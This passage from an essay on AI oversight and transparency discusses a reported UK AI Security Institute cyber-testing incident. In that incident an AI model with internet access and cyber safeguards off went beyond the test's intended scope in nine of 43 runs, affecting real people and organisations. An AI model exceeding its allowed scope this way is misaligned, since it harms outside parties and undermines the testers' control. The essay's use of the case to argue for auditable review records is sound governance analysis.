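A more informative example comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. That rate of 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 11% to 35%) applies only to those test conditions, but readers can see how common the behaviour was. An independent report on the Institute's website accompanied Anthropic's assessment,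 although the Institute itself had chosen to allow internet access.

Even with a well-measured rate, an outsider needs the dated review to judge whether it was sound, including the permissions it covered, the safeguards the reviewers relied on, and the name or role of whoever accepted the risk. Without that record, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the reviewers overlooked web forms or considered them and decided to go ahead. The company needs better categories if the reviewers overlooked the forms, but it may need a different rule about who can accept such a risk if they knowingly went ahead.

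A company could publish the original marks beside the corrected ones, with a reason for each change, and show the sensitive details to a regulator or outside evaluator in confidence. Preparing for that scrutiny can also reveal missed evidence. While gathering files to share with METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic discovered the transcripts that its first scan had missed.
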